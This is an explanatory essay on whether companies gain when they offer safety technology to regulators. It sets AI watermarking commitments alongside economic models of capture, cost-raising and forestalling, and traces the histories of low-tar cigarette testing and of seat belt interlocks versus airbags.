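# When AI companies offer safety technology to regulators, who benefits?

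## Why a company might ask for a safety rule

In July 2023 seven American AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, they agreed to use digital watermarking, which places a detectable but usually imperceptible pattern in the content itself, to help people tell real images from AI-generated ones. The White House's own wording, quoted in ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment* (2023), was looser. Under it, the companies would work with industry peers and standards bodies "towards developing a technical framework" for this purpose. No statute required the commitments, and the White House presented them as an immediate step before a longer-term effort.

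Companies and industries offered technical safeguards long before AI. A technical safeguard here means a device, design, signal or test offered as the way to reduce a harm linked to a product. Cigarette makers sold filters, for example, and online advertisers built an opt-out from tracking. Some of these offers reduced the harm, some raised competitors' costs, and some prevented a stricter rule. A single offer can do all three, so its effects on the risk and on the company's position need to be assessed separately.

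### What regulators do not know

An agency that writes a safety rule has to know what is technically possible and what it would cost, and companies usually know more about both. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) describes how agencies often set a standard before any cheap way of meeting it exists, then depend on the industry to invent one. California's air regulator, for example, relied on oil refiners to show which cleaner gasolines were cost-effective. If the industry finds no cheap method, the agency has good reason to relax the standard.

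AI is a strong example of this dependence on industry. A commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI models are so complex that lawmakers must rely on industry expertise to write rules, and that companies can use this reliance to shift the burden onto others.

The dependence distorts what agencies believe about cost. Estimates of compliance costs tend to be higher before a rule takes effect than afterwards. One possible explanation is that companies exaggerate beforehand. Urpelainen, in *Frontrunners and Laggards*, offers another, which is selection. If only the companies with low costs install the equipment, the costs observed afterwards will be low.

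In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that regulators try to avoid making mistakes, writing rules that are hard to enforce, and angering legislators, and that this pushes them towards simple, uniform requirements. A ready-made device suits such an agency well because somebody else has already designed it and an inspector can check whether it is there.

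### Capture, cost-raising and forestalling

Regulatory capture is the steady shift of regulation towards the interests of the industry it governs. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler thought industries wanted control over the entry of new competitors more than money, because newcomers would share in any subsidy. By his figures, American oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, and $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, except that refiners would have had to split the cash with every new refiner.

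Another of Stigler's examples is closer to safety regulation. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and heavy trucks did damage roads. But protecting roads cannot explain why Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that competed with the railways by serving two or more stations, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

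Stigler's general claim is weaker than this example. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and that his statistics on truck limits across the states fit a rival explanation. He found looser limits where rail hauls were longer, but those states may be thinly populated, so that heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They also object that he assumed that private and public interests conflict without showing that they do, when a rule can serve both. Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further, similarly accepts that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). His example is the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large established firms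 can afford far more easily than small innovators.

Yandle's account explains how such rules find political support. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they oppose drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, back the same laws because their legal competitors have to close for a day. The Baptists supply the public justification, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. The two groups don't have to meet, and the Baptists can be sincere. They may also be right about the harm of alcohol, so a bootlegger's support is poor evidence against a rule.

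The bootlegger gains by raising rivals' costs. A firm can profit from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, even if its own costs rise too. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to take a loss first. Its rivals cut their output at once, the price rises, and the firm profits even if they stay in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

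They also worked out that a dominant firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. How far the price rises depends on how much the smaller firms' costs go up and how easily customers can turn elsewhere. The strategy fails if all customers would leave at the slightest price increase.

Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. An executive of its competitor Maytag complained, in a remark Puller quotes, that Whirlpool believed regulations "can be used to their competitive advantage". In the 1980s Chrysler, which had already dropped many of its large cars, favoured a higher fuel economy standard, which General Motors and Ford generally opposed.

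Forestalling, by contrast, means offering a milder measure so that a stricter rule is delayed, weakened or dropped. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled it on the way an established firm deters a new competitor. In their model, the newcomer is the public, and entering politics takes effort. If firms voluntarily clean up enough, the remaining gain from a law no longer justifies campaigning for it. Consistent with the theory, they found that firms cut releases of toxic chemicals when there was a greater threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups.

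*Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Lyon, 2003), published in the magazine *Regulation*, gives a plainer example. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical companies found that the public trusted them about as much as it trusted tobacco firms. Their trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. One of the programme's main aims was to prevent government intervention.

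Lyon thinks the public is usually not worse off when this works, because citizens who find the voluntary measure inadequate can still campaign, with resources they have saved in the meantime. His argument assumes that citizens can tell whether the measure works. They can do so fairly well when factories report their emissions, but less well when a product's effect appears only after years of use. Lyon also saw a danger in voluntary programmes that governments sponsor, because an industry that expects a subsidised voluntary scheme to replace a defeated bill has more reason to spend money on defeating the bill. He describes how the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in 1993, abandoned it by June under heavy opposition, and put forward subsidies and voluntary programmes later that year.

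A company's position on the stricter rule is therefore a useful clue to its motive. A company that is forestalling would prefer that the rule never pass, while one that is raising its rivals' costs wants the rule and may lobby for it.

### A worked example

The simplest version of the market model in Puller's article shows how a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. Two firms, a leader and a rival, sell the same product. The price at which everything sells is 1 minus their total output. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the other's output as given. Economists call this Cournot competition.

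If the leader's cost per unit is *a* and the rival's is *b*, the leader's best output is (1 − 2*a* + *b*)/3. Its margin on each unit, the price minus its cost, is the same number, so its profit is (1 − 2*a* + *b*)²/9. Swapping *a* and *b* gives the rival's profit. Without a rule, neither firm has any cost. Suppose a safety rule costs the leader 0.05 per unit and the rival 0.20.

| | No rule | With the rule |
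|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| Leader's output | 0.333 | 0.367 |
| Rival's output | 0.333 | 0.217 |
| Leader's profit | 0.111 | 0.134 |
| Rival's profit | 0.111 | 0.047 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.222 | 0.170 |

The safety rule costs the leader money on every unit, yet its profit rises by about a fifth. The price goes up by 0.083, which is more than the rule adds to the leader's cost per unit, and the leader sells more because the rival has cut back.

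By the same formula, the leader's profit exceeds 1/9 exactly when −2*a* + *b* is positive, meaning the rival's cost is more than twice the leader's. With costs of 0.05 and 0.08, the leader's profit would fall to 0.107, and the leader would have reason to oppose the rule.

Whether the rule benefits society depends on how much harm it prevents. The two companies' profits plus consumer surplus total 0.444 without the rule and 0.352 with it, a loss of 0.093. Output without the rule was 0.667. If each unit made without the safeguard does harm worth 0.20 to other people, and the safeguard removes all of it, the rule prevents harm worth 0.133 and society gains 0.040. If the harm is only 0.05 per unit, the rule prevents 0.033 and society loses 0.060. Society breaks even when the harm is about 0.14 per unit. The leader's profit under the rule is 0.134 whatever the harm, so a regulator cannot infer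 from the leader's support that the rule is worth having.

In Puller's full model, the regulator announces a standard, the firms invest in cheaper ways to comply, the regulator revises the standard based on the results, and then the firms compete. A firm that finds a cheaper method can therefore expect a stricter standard, which Puller calls the ratchet effect. A monopolist responds by not innovating. In his simulation, the regulator then removes 77% of the harm per unit, compared with 90% if it could commit to a standard in advance. With two competing firms, it removes 97% without that commitment and 98% with it. Neither firm holds back, because its rival could innovate and gain an advantage from the tighter standard. This incentive to innovate is weaker if rivals can copy the technology.

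Unequal costs complicate this result. When the rival's costs were moderately above the leader's, the leader had almost no reason to innovate further, since the regulator would ease the standard to keep the market competitive. When they were much higher, the leader innovated heavily, the regulator tightened the standard and the rival left the market, but consumers and the environment still gained. When they were higher still, the regulator set no standard and pollution stayed high. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to the equations and numbers he chose, but at least one regulator has faced a similar dilemma. In 1998 the US Department of Energy worried that setting a refrigerator standard at the level of the most efficient firm would raise antitrust problems.

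### When adopting first is believable

Everyone in Puller's model knows what compliance costs. Real regulators often do not, and they can learn little by asking the leader. If the leader would gain from the rule whether compliance was cheap or expensive, it would say compliance was cheap either way. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) treats such statements as "cheap talk". The rival's complaints are no better as evidence, since the rival would lose from the rule in both cases.

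The leader's actions can be more informative. A costly signal is an action that reveals what a company knows, because the company would not find it worth doing if it knew otherwise. In Denicolò's model, the signal is adopting the cleaner technology before any rule requires it. Both firms know whether the technology is cheap or expensive, and in either case it costs the rival more than the leader. The regulator cares only about total welfare, which the rule would increase only if the technology were cheap. At first, the regulator thinks this is too unlikely to justify the rule. In the first of two periods, the leader may adopt the technology while its rival keeps using the old one. The regulator sees whether the leader has done so, then decides whether to impose the rule in the second period.

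One of Denicolò's numerical examples shows why this can work. It uses the same market as before. The technology costs the leader either nothing or 0.125 per unit, and it costs the rival 0.25 more per unit.

A leader whose cost is 0.125 competes at a disadvantage if it adopts early. It earns 0.063 in the first period instead of 0.111, a sacrifice of 0.049. If the rule follows, it earns 0.141 in the second period, 0.030 more than it would have earned without the rule. Adopting early is therefore worthwhile only if the second period counts for more than 1.65 times the first. A leader whose cost is zero sacrifices nothing by adopting early and gains 0.063 if the rule follows. So as long as the second period counts for less than 1.65 times the first, only the zero-cost leader adopts early. The regulator can then infer the leader's cost from whether it adopts early, and it imposes the rule exactly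 when the rule is worth having.

Above 1.65, the high-cost leader has a reason to imitate the low-cost one. Early adoption becomes ambiguous, and companies sometimes adopt even when a stricter rule is not worth having. Denicolò calls this "over-overcompliance". His formulas show how bad it can get. Suppose the harm is 0.20 per unit, the regulator initially puts the chance that compliance is cheap at one in five, and the later period counts three times as much as the earlier one. The high-cost leader then adopts early about half the time, and the regulator responds to early adoption by imposing the rule about 55% of the time. Two out of three of the resulting rules are mistakes. The third does just enough good to cancel out the other two, so on average the second period goes no better than if the regulator had never acted. (There is also an equilibrium in which nobody adopts early and no rule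 appears. Denicolò finds it less plausible.)

Lyon was more hopeful in 2003. He thought signalling would benefit society as long as policymakers weighed environmental quality, profits and prices even-handedly, and he worried mainly about regulators who favoured a domestic firm. Denicolò's regulator is even-handed and still makes the wrong decision, because the signal costs the company too little relative to what it can gain. The later period may count for more simply because it lasts longer, and a rule that stays in force for decades is a large reward for adopting the technology a year or two early. However, Denicolò notes that the threshold of 1.65 would be higher if the company could not switch back to the old technology, so a commitment that the company cannot reverse is better evidence than a pilot scheme.

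Denicolò calls his conditions restrictive and does not expect them to explain every case. Urpelainen reaches a compatible conclusion from a different model. In it, companies act voluntarily to bring about rules that keep newcomers out, but the regulator still gains a credible commitment and a better estimate of the cost.

### What to ask of each case

All of these models assume that the technology removes the harm. In practice this is often disputed, and a safeguard that passes a laboratory test may do little once people use the product in their own way. So the first question about any offer is whether the harm fell in real use. In the worked example, the company's motive depends mainly on how costs are distributed, so the next question is who paid: the company, its competitors or its customers. If the company made the offer to forestall a rule, one also has to ask what rule the offer displaced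 and what the public gave up in exchange. Finally, a leader keeps its advantage only as long as others cannot easily copy the safeguard or certify their own, so it matters who controls the technology, or the test that decides whether a product passes.

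## Filtered and low-tar cigarettes

Between 1950 and 1954, epidemiologists in the United States and Britain showed that cigarette smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer. In 1953, researchers produced cancers in mice by painting tobacco tar on their backs. (Tar is the particles in smoke minus their nicotine and water.) Many smokers quit. Cigarette makers responded by adding filters, and filter brands grew from 1.4% of American sales in 1952 to more than 40% by the end of the decade, according to *Illusion of filtration*.

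The fullest account of what followed is the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), usually called Monograph 13. Written with access to internal company documents, it describes early filter advertisements that announced scientific discoveries and hinted at medical endorsement, without tests showing that smokers inhaled less tar. The companies later added "light" brands, with roughly 7 to 15 milligrams of tar per cigarette, and "ultra-light" brands with less.

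### An official number for tar

Those milligram figures came from a smoking machine. In March 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, told the major manufacturers that they could state the tar and nicotine yields of their cigarettes if they made no health claims alongside the figures and had records of tests by a standard procedure, the Cambridge Filter Method. The Commission stressed in the Federal Register (2008) that it had never required companies to publish yields. The manufacturers agreed among themselves in 1970 to put the figures in advertisements. But the Commission reported average yields for every year from 1968, and the procedure became known as "the FTC method".

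The machine drew a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette had burned down to a fixed length. Tobacco industry researchers had chosen these settings, more or less arbitrarily, in the 1930s, when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and of similar size. The Commission knew that people did not smoke this way, but it wanted a uniform comparison so that a smoker worried about cancer could pick a brand with less tar. That would work if brands that scored low on the machine also gave people less tar, even if the figures were wrong.

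As measured by smoking machines, average tar per cigarette, weighted by sales, fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997, and nicotine fell by about a third.

### Why the machine misled

Ventilation lowered the figures more than any other change. Manufacturers made rings of tiny holes in the paper around the filter, usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end. The machine left these holes open, so air diluted the smoke in each puff. Among 32 American brands tested in the late 1990s, the proportion of air ranged from zero to 83%.

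A smoker can offset ventilation by taking a larger puff. If a fraction *d* of each puff is air, the smoker has to draw 35/(1 − *d*) millilitres to get as much smoke as an unventilated 35-millilitre puff provides. For Marlboro Lights, with 23% air, that is 45 millilitres. For a brand with 40% air it is 58, and for Carlton 100s, with 83%, it is 206, which is more than most people could manage. Across 32 studies, smokers averaged 43 millilitres a puff and waited 34 seconds between puffs, compared with 35 millilitres and 58 seconds for the machine. Ventilation also made cigarettes easier to draw on and the smoke less harsh, so a larger puff took little effort.

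Smokers could also cover the holes with their lips or fingers, often without knowing the holes were there. On the machine, taping over all the holes of a 4.4-milligram cigarette raised its tar to 12.6 milligrams. In experiments that measured carbon monoxide in smokers' breath, covering the holes more than doubled the intake from a 1-milligram brand but made no difference with Marlboro Lights. Judging by tar stains, Kozlowski and colleagues found signs of covered holes on 58% of discarded ultra-light filters, while industry scientists, judging by traces of saliva, found them on only 15% of British smokers' filters. The National Cancer Institute concluded that covered holes mattered mainly for the lowest-tar brands, and that smokers of ordinary lights mostly took more and bigger puffs.

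Other design changes exploited the machine's fixed timing and stopping point. Faster-burning paper meant the machine took fewer puffs. A longer paper wrap around the filter made the machine stop sooner, leaving tobacco under the wrap that a person could still smoke.

Smokers behaved this way because they were addicted to nicotine and adjusted their smoking to keep up their dose. Cigarette smoke contains tar and nicotine in fairly steady proportions, so smokers who made up for the lost nicotine took in the missing tar as well.

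Jarvis and colleagues estimated how much nicotine 2,031 adult smokers in the 1998 Health Survey for England absorbed per cigarette. They did this by testing the smokers' saliva for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine.

| Machine yield of the brands smoked | Average machine yield of nicotine | Estimated intake per cigarette |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 mg | 0.14 mg | 1.17 mg |
| 0.4 to 0.75 mg | 0.57 mg | 1.22 mg |
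| Above 0.75 mg | 0.91 mg | 1.31 mg |

The machine-measured yield of the strongest group was six and a half times that of the weakest, but the smokers' intake differed by 12%. After Jarvis and colleagues allowed for other differences between smokers, a brand's official yield explained less than 1% of the variation in cotinine.

These smokers had chosen their own brands, so heavily addicted people may have picked the low-yield cigarettes that satisfied them. Experiments that assign brands avoid that problem. Frost and colleagues (1995) moved 434 smokers to cigarettes with about half their usual yield and followed them for six months. Cotinine fell by 11% in those who switched at once and by 6% in those who switched gradually, although the participants were also smoking fewer cigarettes. Switching to low-yield brands therefore reduced intake slightly, but by much less than the reduction in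 yield.

An independent laboratory would have obtained the same low numbers, because the test procedure itself was at fault. Setting legal limits on those numbers doesn't fix the procedure either. A 2014 European Union directive caps tar at 10 milligrams per cigarette, and *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs* identifies filter ventilation as a key way to comply. Philip Morris had planned since 1977 to lower the yields of its Marlboro cigarettes in Europe mainly by increasing ventilation. By the late 1990s, full-flavour Marlboros had about twice as much filter ventilation in Britain as in the United States.

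### What the companies knew

In 1961, a Philip Morris research executive anticipated that smokers would try to maintain their nicotine intake. In 1975 the company compared people smoking Marlboro Lights with people smoking regular Marlboros, and an internal memo reported that the regular Marlboro smokers "did not achieve any reduction in smoke intake" from the lighter cigarette. A 1977 British American Tobacco document raised the question of whether the company should "'cheat' smokers by 'cheating' League Tables", meaning the official rankings of brands by yield. By the 1980s its scientists were designing "compensatable" filters, testing whether delivery rose at least in proportion when a smoking machine took a larger puff.

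Competitors did expose one such filter. Brown & Williamson's Barclay brand used a filter with plastic channels that a smoker's lips could block or crush, and the brand tested at 1 milligram of tar under the FTC method. Rival manufacturers complained to the Commission, and in 1985 the courts agreed that the method could not give accurate figures for this type of filter. The rivals had an obvious interest in reporting a design that only one company sold, but much less reason to report the ventilation holes they used themselves.

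Company files also described alternatives, including filters that removed particular toxins and palladium catalysts that lowered the level of carcinogens in smoke. None led to a product scientifically shown to reduce harm. Monograph 13 attributes this to the companies' public position that smoking caused no disease. To advertise a cigarette as less harmful, a company would have had to admit that its existing cigarettes were dangerous.

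### Lung cancer by type of cigarette

Studies in the late 1960s and 1970s found lower lung cancer risk in people who smoked filtered or lower-tar cigarettes. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* combined 14 estimates from nine studies and found that smokers in the highest tar groups had 1.42 times the risk of those in the lowest (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.71).

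The National Cancer Institute doubted that the cigarettes themselves explained the difference. People who choose low-tar brands tend to worry more about their health and may be more likely to quit, which lowers their risk whatever brand they smoked. Many studies also adjusted for the number of cigarettes smoked per day. If switching to a weaker brand makes people smoke more cigarettes, that adjustment leaves out part of the harm of switching. The Institute gave more weight to two American Cancer Society studies begun more than 20 years apart. The tar yields of participants' cigarettes fell sharply between the two studies, yet the lung cancer risk of smoking rose, even after adjusting for how much and how long people had smoked. The Institute concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no benefit to public health.

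*Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer* (Harris, Thun and colleagues, 2004) compared tar levels directly, using the later of those two studies. That study recorded the brands people smoked in 1982 and counted lung cancer deaths over the next six years among about 940,000 smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked. Compared with men who smoked medium-tar filter cigarettes, men who smoked low-tar brands had 1.02 times the risk of dying from lung cancer, and those who smoked very low-tar brands had 1.17 times the risk. For women the figures were 0.95 and 0.98. None of these differences was statistically significant. Smokers of unfiltered cigarettes had a higher risk, 1.44 times for men and 1.64 times for women. Men who had quit by age 35 had only 6% of the risk of medium-tar smokers.

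Smokers of very low-tar brands in the study had used them for only four or five years on average, so it could not test the effect of smoking only those brands from adolescence. Another limit is that Harris had testified for plaintiffs in tobacco litigation. A later analysis of 14,123 participants in an American lung cancer screening trial showed the same pattern. AuntMinnie's *'Light' cigarettes don't reduce lung cancer mortality* reports no statistically significant mortality benefit from light or ultra-light cigarettes. Healio's *Lung cancer risk 40% greater in unfiltered cigarette smokers* (2019) covers the higher risk from unfiltered cigarettes.

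The evidence for the filter itself is therefore somewhat better than the evidence for low tar, though still uncertain. Smokers of unfiltered cigarettes may differ from other smokers in ways these studies did not measure. *Illusion of filtration* adds that past studies did not account for the amount of tobacco in each cigarette, which could explain some of the benefit they credited to the filter.

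A safeguard that does nothing can still lead to deaths if smokers rely on it instead of quitting. Many smokers chose low-yield brands because they were worried about their health, and Monograph 13 found that companies aimed these brands at people who were thinking of quitting. The evidence that low-tar brands kept customers smoking is stronger than any evidence that they displaced a particular law.

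### The industry's defence

Health officials had wanted low-tar cigarettes too. In 1966 the US Public Health Service said that most of the evidence pointed to less harm from smoke with less tar and nicotine. In 1970 *The Epidermis and the Respiratory Tract as Bioassay Systems in Tobacco Carcinogenesis* still predicted that smokers of the day would face a lower risk than smokers in 1950, unless they smoked more. Monograph 13 accepts that the officials drew a valid conclusion from what they knew, but says they underestimated both the strength of addiction and the companies' ability to design cigarettes that gave low tar readings on smoking machines.

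A 1974 Philip Morris memo argued that the company had no moral duty to tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that some smokers got more tar than the rating, because the health department evidently knew that smokers varied their intake. In 2008 Philip Morris told the Supreme Court that the Commission had required companies to disclose yields and had authorised words such as "light". Jon Leibowitz, an FTC commissioner, replied in a statement attached to the 2008 notice that the Commission had done neither.

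The defence is weakest on what the companies did not disclose. In 2006 a federal judge, ruling in the Justice Department's racketeering case against the major tobacco companies, found that they had promoted light cigarettes as less harmful "in order to keep people smoking and sustain corporate revenues". The judge also found that the companies had recognised internally that these cigarettes were no less harmful, and had not told regulators how much they knew about how smokers compensate. The ruling barred them from using terms such as "light", and they appealed.

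The Commission had doubted its own test since at least 1994, when it asked the National Cancer Institute to convene experts on it. In 1997 it proposed changes. The companies argued for keeping the existing method, while public health agencies asked the Commission to wait for a broader scientific review. The Commission withdrew the 1966 guidance in November 2008. All four major manufacturers objected, warning that consumers would be confused. Philip Morris also warned of a new "tar derby" in which each company would choose its own measurement method. The Commission answered that the test's figures were "confusing at best", and that it could hardly warn smokers against them while advertisements implied that it endorsed them. It also admitted that it lacked the expertise to design a replacement.

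### The market leader backs regulation

Three of the objecting companies, Liggett, Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds, also argued that the Commission should wait for Congress, which was considering a bill to put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Commission replied in its Federal Register notice that such bills had failed for over a decade and that most tobacco manufacturers had opposed them. Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, was the exception.

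Philip Morris's support for FDA regulation was a reversal. The industry had fought the FDA's 1990s attempt to regulate cigarettes and won in the Supreme Court. But in 1998, as *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes, Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits. A 1999 internal Philip Morris presentation, quoted in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*, called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled questions such as how to measure harm reduction. The company then backed the FDA bill, which failed in 2004 and became law in 2009.

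Rivals, led by R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, said the law would protect the market leader, and opponents nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris already sold about half of all American cigarettes. Advertising limits would make it harder for smaller brands to win over Marlboro smokers, and requiring FDA approval would slow new products that might compete. A large company could also spread compliance costs over more sales. This would be a case of raising rivals' costs, though Philip Morris's legal troubles gave it other reasons to want settled rules and a better reputation.

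The law also had supporters with no stake in Marlboro's market share. Pamela Jones Harbour, another FTC commissioner, urged Congress in 2008 to pass it so that FDA scientists could analyse and regulate what went into tobacco products. Some tobacco control researchers disagreed. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, published in the year the law passed, objected that requiring regulators to consider whether a standard was technically achievable and whether it could create demand for contraband would invite years of lawsuits. It also criticised the law's federal preemption, which stopped states from setting their own product standards except on fire safety, where they had already acted while the industry blocked a federal rule.

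The Act gave authority over tar and nicotine measurement, including the choice of method, to an agency with its own scientists. The Commission had been asking Congress to do this for more than ten years.

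## Seat belt interlocks and belt laws instead of airbags

American cars had seat belts by the late 1960s, but few people wore them. One survey of drivers of 1968 to 1971 models found that 16% wore lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9% in small cities. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, therefore wanted "passive restraints", which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. The two types were the airbag and the automatic belt, which stays fixed to the door and settles around the occupant as the door closes. By early 1971 NHTSA had ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints to the front seats of every car built after 15 August 1973.

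Albaum's *Safety Sells* (2005) gives the fullest history of what happened next. Albaum was an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, and he doesn't pretend to be neutral.

### The Oval Office meeting

On 27 April 1971 Henry Ford II, chairman of Ford, and Lee Iacocca, its president, met President Nixon for 35 minutes. Nixon secretly taped the conversation. In the transcript, which accompanies Frontline's *Rollover*, he called his views "extremely pro-business". Iacocca complained that regulators expected the new safety equipment to add $50 to the price of a car when it would add $250. A White House memo three days later gave the Department of Transportation's estimate that airbags would cost $100 a car in 1973 and $150 to $200 by 1975. The department expected them to save 600 lives in the first year and 5,500 in the tenth, when nearly every car on the road would have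 them.

On the day of that memo, Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman phoned John Volpe, the transportation secretary, and told him the president wanted the order suspended. According to Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002), Volpe called this a mistake but agreed to comply. In October his department postponed passive restraints by two years, to August 1975. In the meantime carmakers could install ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the front belts were fastened.

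Ford had promoted the interlock more than any other American company, though Peugeot, Renault and seat belt makers had suggested it too. Nader's *Iacocca's GW Commencement Speech on Auto Safety* cites a December 1970 letter in which Ford urged NHTSA to accept the interlock as a substitute for passive restraints. Nader, a prominent critic of the car industry, also says that Henry Ford pressed Nixon for it. The audible parts of the tape don't mention the interlock, and Albaum found no direct evidence that the White House proposed it. He thinks the proposal emerged from the negotiations that followed Nixon's order.

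Ford and Chrysler's motive is easier to establish. Volpe wrote to the White House in August 1971 that the two companies expected to prove that belts with interlocks would save as many lives as passive restraints, so that the airbag requirement would eventually "fully disappear". They were forestalling, or offering a milder measure to head off a stricter one. Company heads also told the White House that they found the postponed rule "entirely acceptable", but would say publicly, for political purposes, that they had wanted a later date. Their public complaints would therefore have overstated the rule's burden.

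Automakers were divided over the interlock. General Motors, which planned to put airbags in a small number of cars, opposed it because it doubted the device's reliability. Chrysler also opposed it, though both companies welcomed the delay. NHTSA cited no research showing that interlocks worked, because none existed. Douglas Toms, who ran the agency, later said the interlock let it grant the delay while doing something likely to raise belt use.

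### The interlock on the road

The interlock appeared on 1974 models. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the engine would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were either latched or pulled out more than four inches. Drivers had defeated earlier warning buzzers by leaving the belt permanently fastened behind the seat or by knotting it so that it could not retract, and the designers wanted to prevent both tricks.

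The interlock worked much better than the buzzers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had found that 18% of drivers wore belts in cars with a buzzer and warning light and 16% in cars without, a difference that was not statistically significant. When it observed 606 drivers of interlock cars, 44% were wearing both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8% in cars with the buzzer. Surveys by General Motors and Ford found higher rates, though Ford's covered people it had invited to discuss their new cars. Toms had said that belt use of 80 to 85% might justify abandoning passive restraints. In March 1974 NHTSA put use with the interlock at about 60% and expected it to fall as owners learned to disconnect the device.

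Owners hated the interlock. By October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about it, over 98% of them hostile, and newspapers carried stories of stranded motorists. *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw as saying that Congress got more letters about the interlock than about Nixon's firing of the Watergate special prosecutor. The leaders of Ford and General Motors joined the calls to end the requirement. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 against it, and President Gerald Ford signed the ban in October. The version in the U.S. Code (2009) barred federal safety standards from requiring an interlock or letting carmakers comply by using one, and it limited warning buzzers to eight seconds. In a 1979 speech Iacocca listed the interlock among the "gimcrack devices" that he said regulators had dreamed up.

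The interlock had displaced airbags, and the backlash against it continued to hinder them even after Congress banned the device. The same 1974 act required NHTSA to submit any standard requiring more than seat belts to Congress, which could veto it. The agency put off a final decision on a new passive restraint rule while Congress argued. Lawmakers also scrapped a programme of grants for states that made belt use compulsory, although in the Australian state of Victoria, the first to pass such a law, use had risen to 75% in metropolitan areas.

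### The repeal and the State Farm decision

In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive restraint requirement because he expected the public to resist it. His successor, Brock Adams, reinstated it in 1977, with the requirement to apply to large cars from the 1982 model year and to all cars by 1984. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The rule set the level of protection and let the companies choose the device.

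This freedom nearly ended the rule. In 1977 the agency had assumed that carmakers would put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners would be able to detach most of these belts permanently. Under the Reagan administration, NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might do little good, and repealed the requirement.

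Insurers sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Ins. Co.* (1983), Justice White wrote for the Court that an agency must justify repealing a safety standard with reasons, just as it must when adopting one. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to do so, because it never considered simply requiring airbags. Five also thought it had dismissed the benefits of detachable belts too quickly. White reasoned that the industry's preference for an ineffective device didn't justify dropping a standard that a better device could meet. The Court sent the question back to the agency without ordering airbags.

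### Dole's condition

On 11 July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, Reagan's transportation secretary, issued a rule requiring carmakers to put automatic protection in 10% of cars built after 1 September 1986, rising in steps to every car built after 1 September 1989. But the requirement would lapse if, by 1 April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed laws making belt use compulsory. To count, a law had to carry a penalty of at least $25, allow only medical exemptions, and let courts reduce the damages of crash victims who had not worn belts.

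Critics called this condition the "trapdoor" and pointed out that belt laws in the 16 most populous states would be enough to meet it. Albaum attributes the idea to Dole's staff. Carmakers had asked for compulsory belt laws for years, but most objected to tying them to the airbag question. But once the rule was out, every qualifying law brought them closer to escaping it. They set up a campaign group, Traffic Safety Now, which the Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign* describes as the main force behind the state laws passed after 1984. Iacocca, by then head of Chrysler, lobbied state legislators himself.

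The best-known figure for the industry's spending is $100 million, but it comes from the National Motorists Association, a drivers' group that opposed the laws, and is not an audited total. For comparison, an insurers' association spent more than $280,000 on a California belt law in the first half of 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$36 Million Buys Clout in the Capitol*. The insurers' bill also required automatic protection in new cars.

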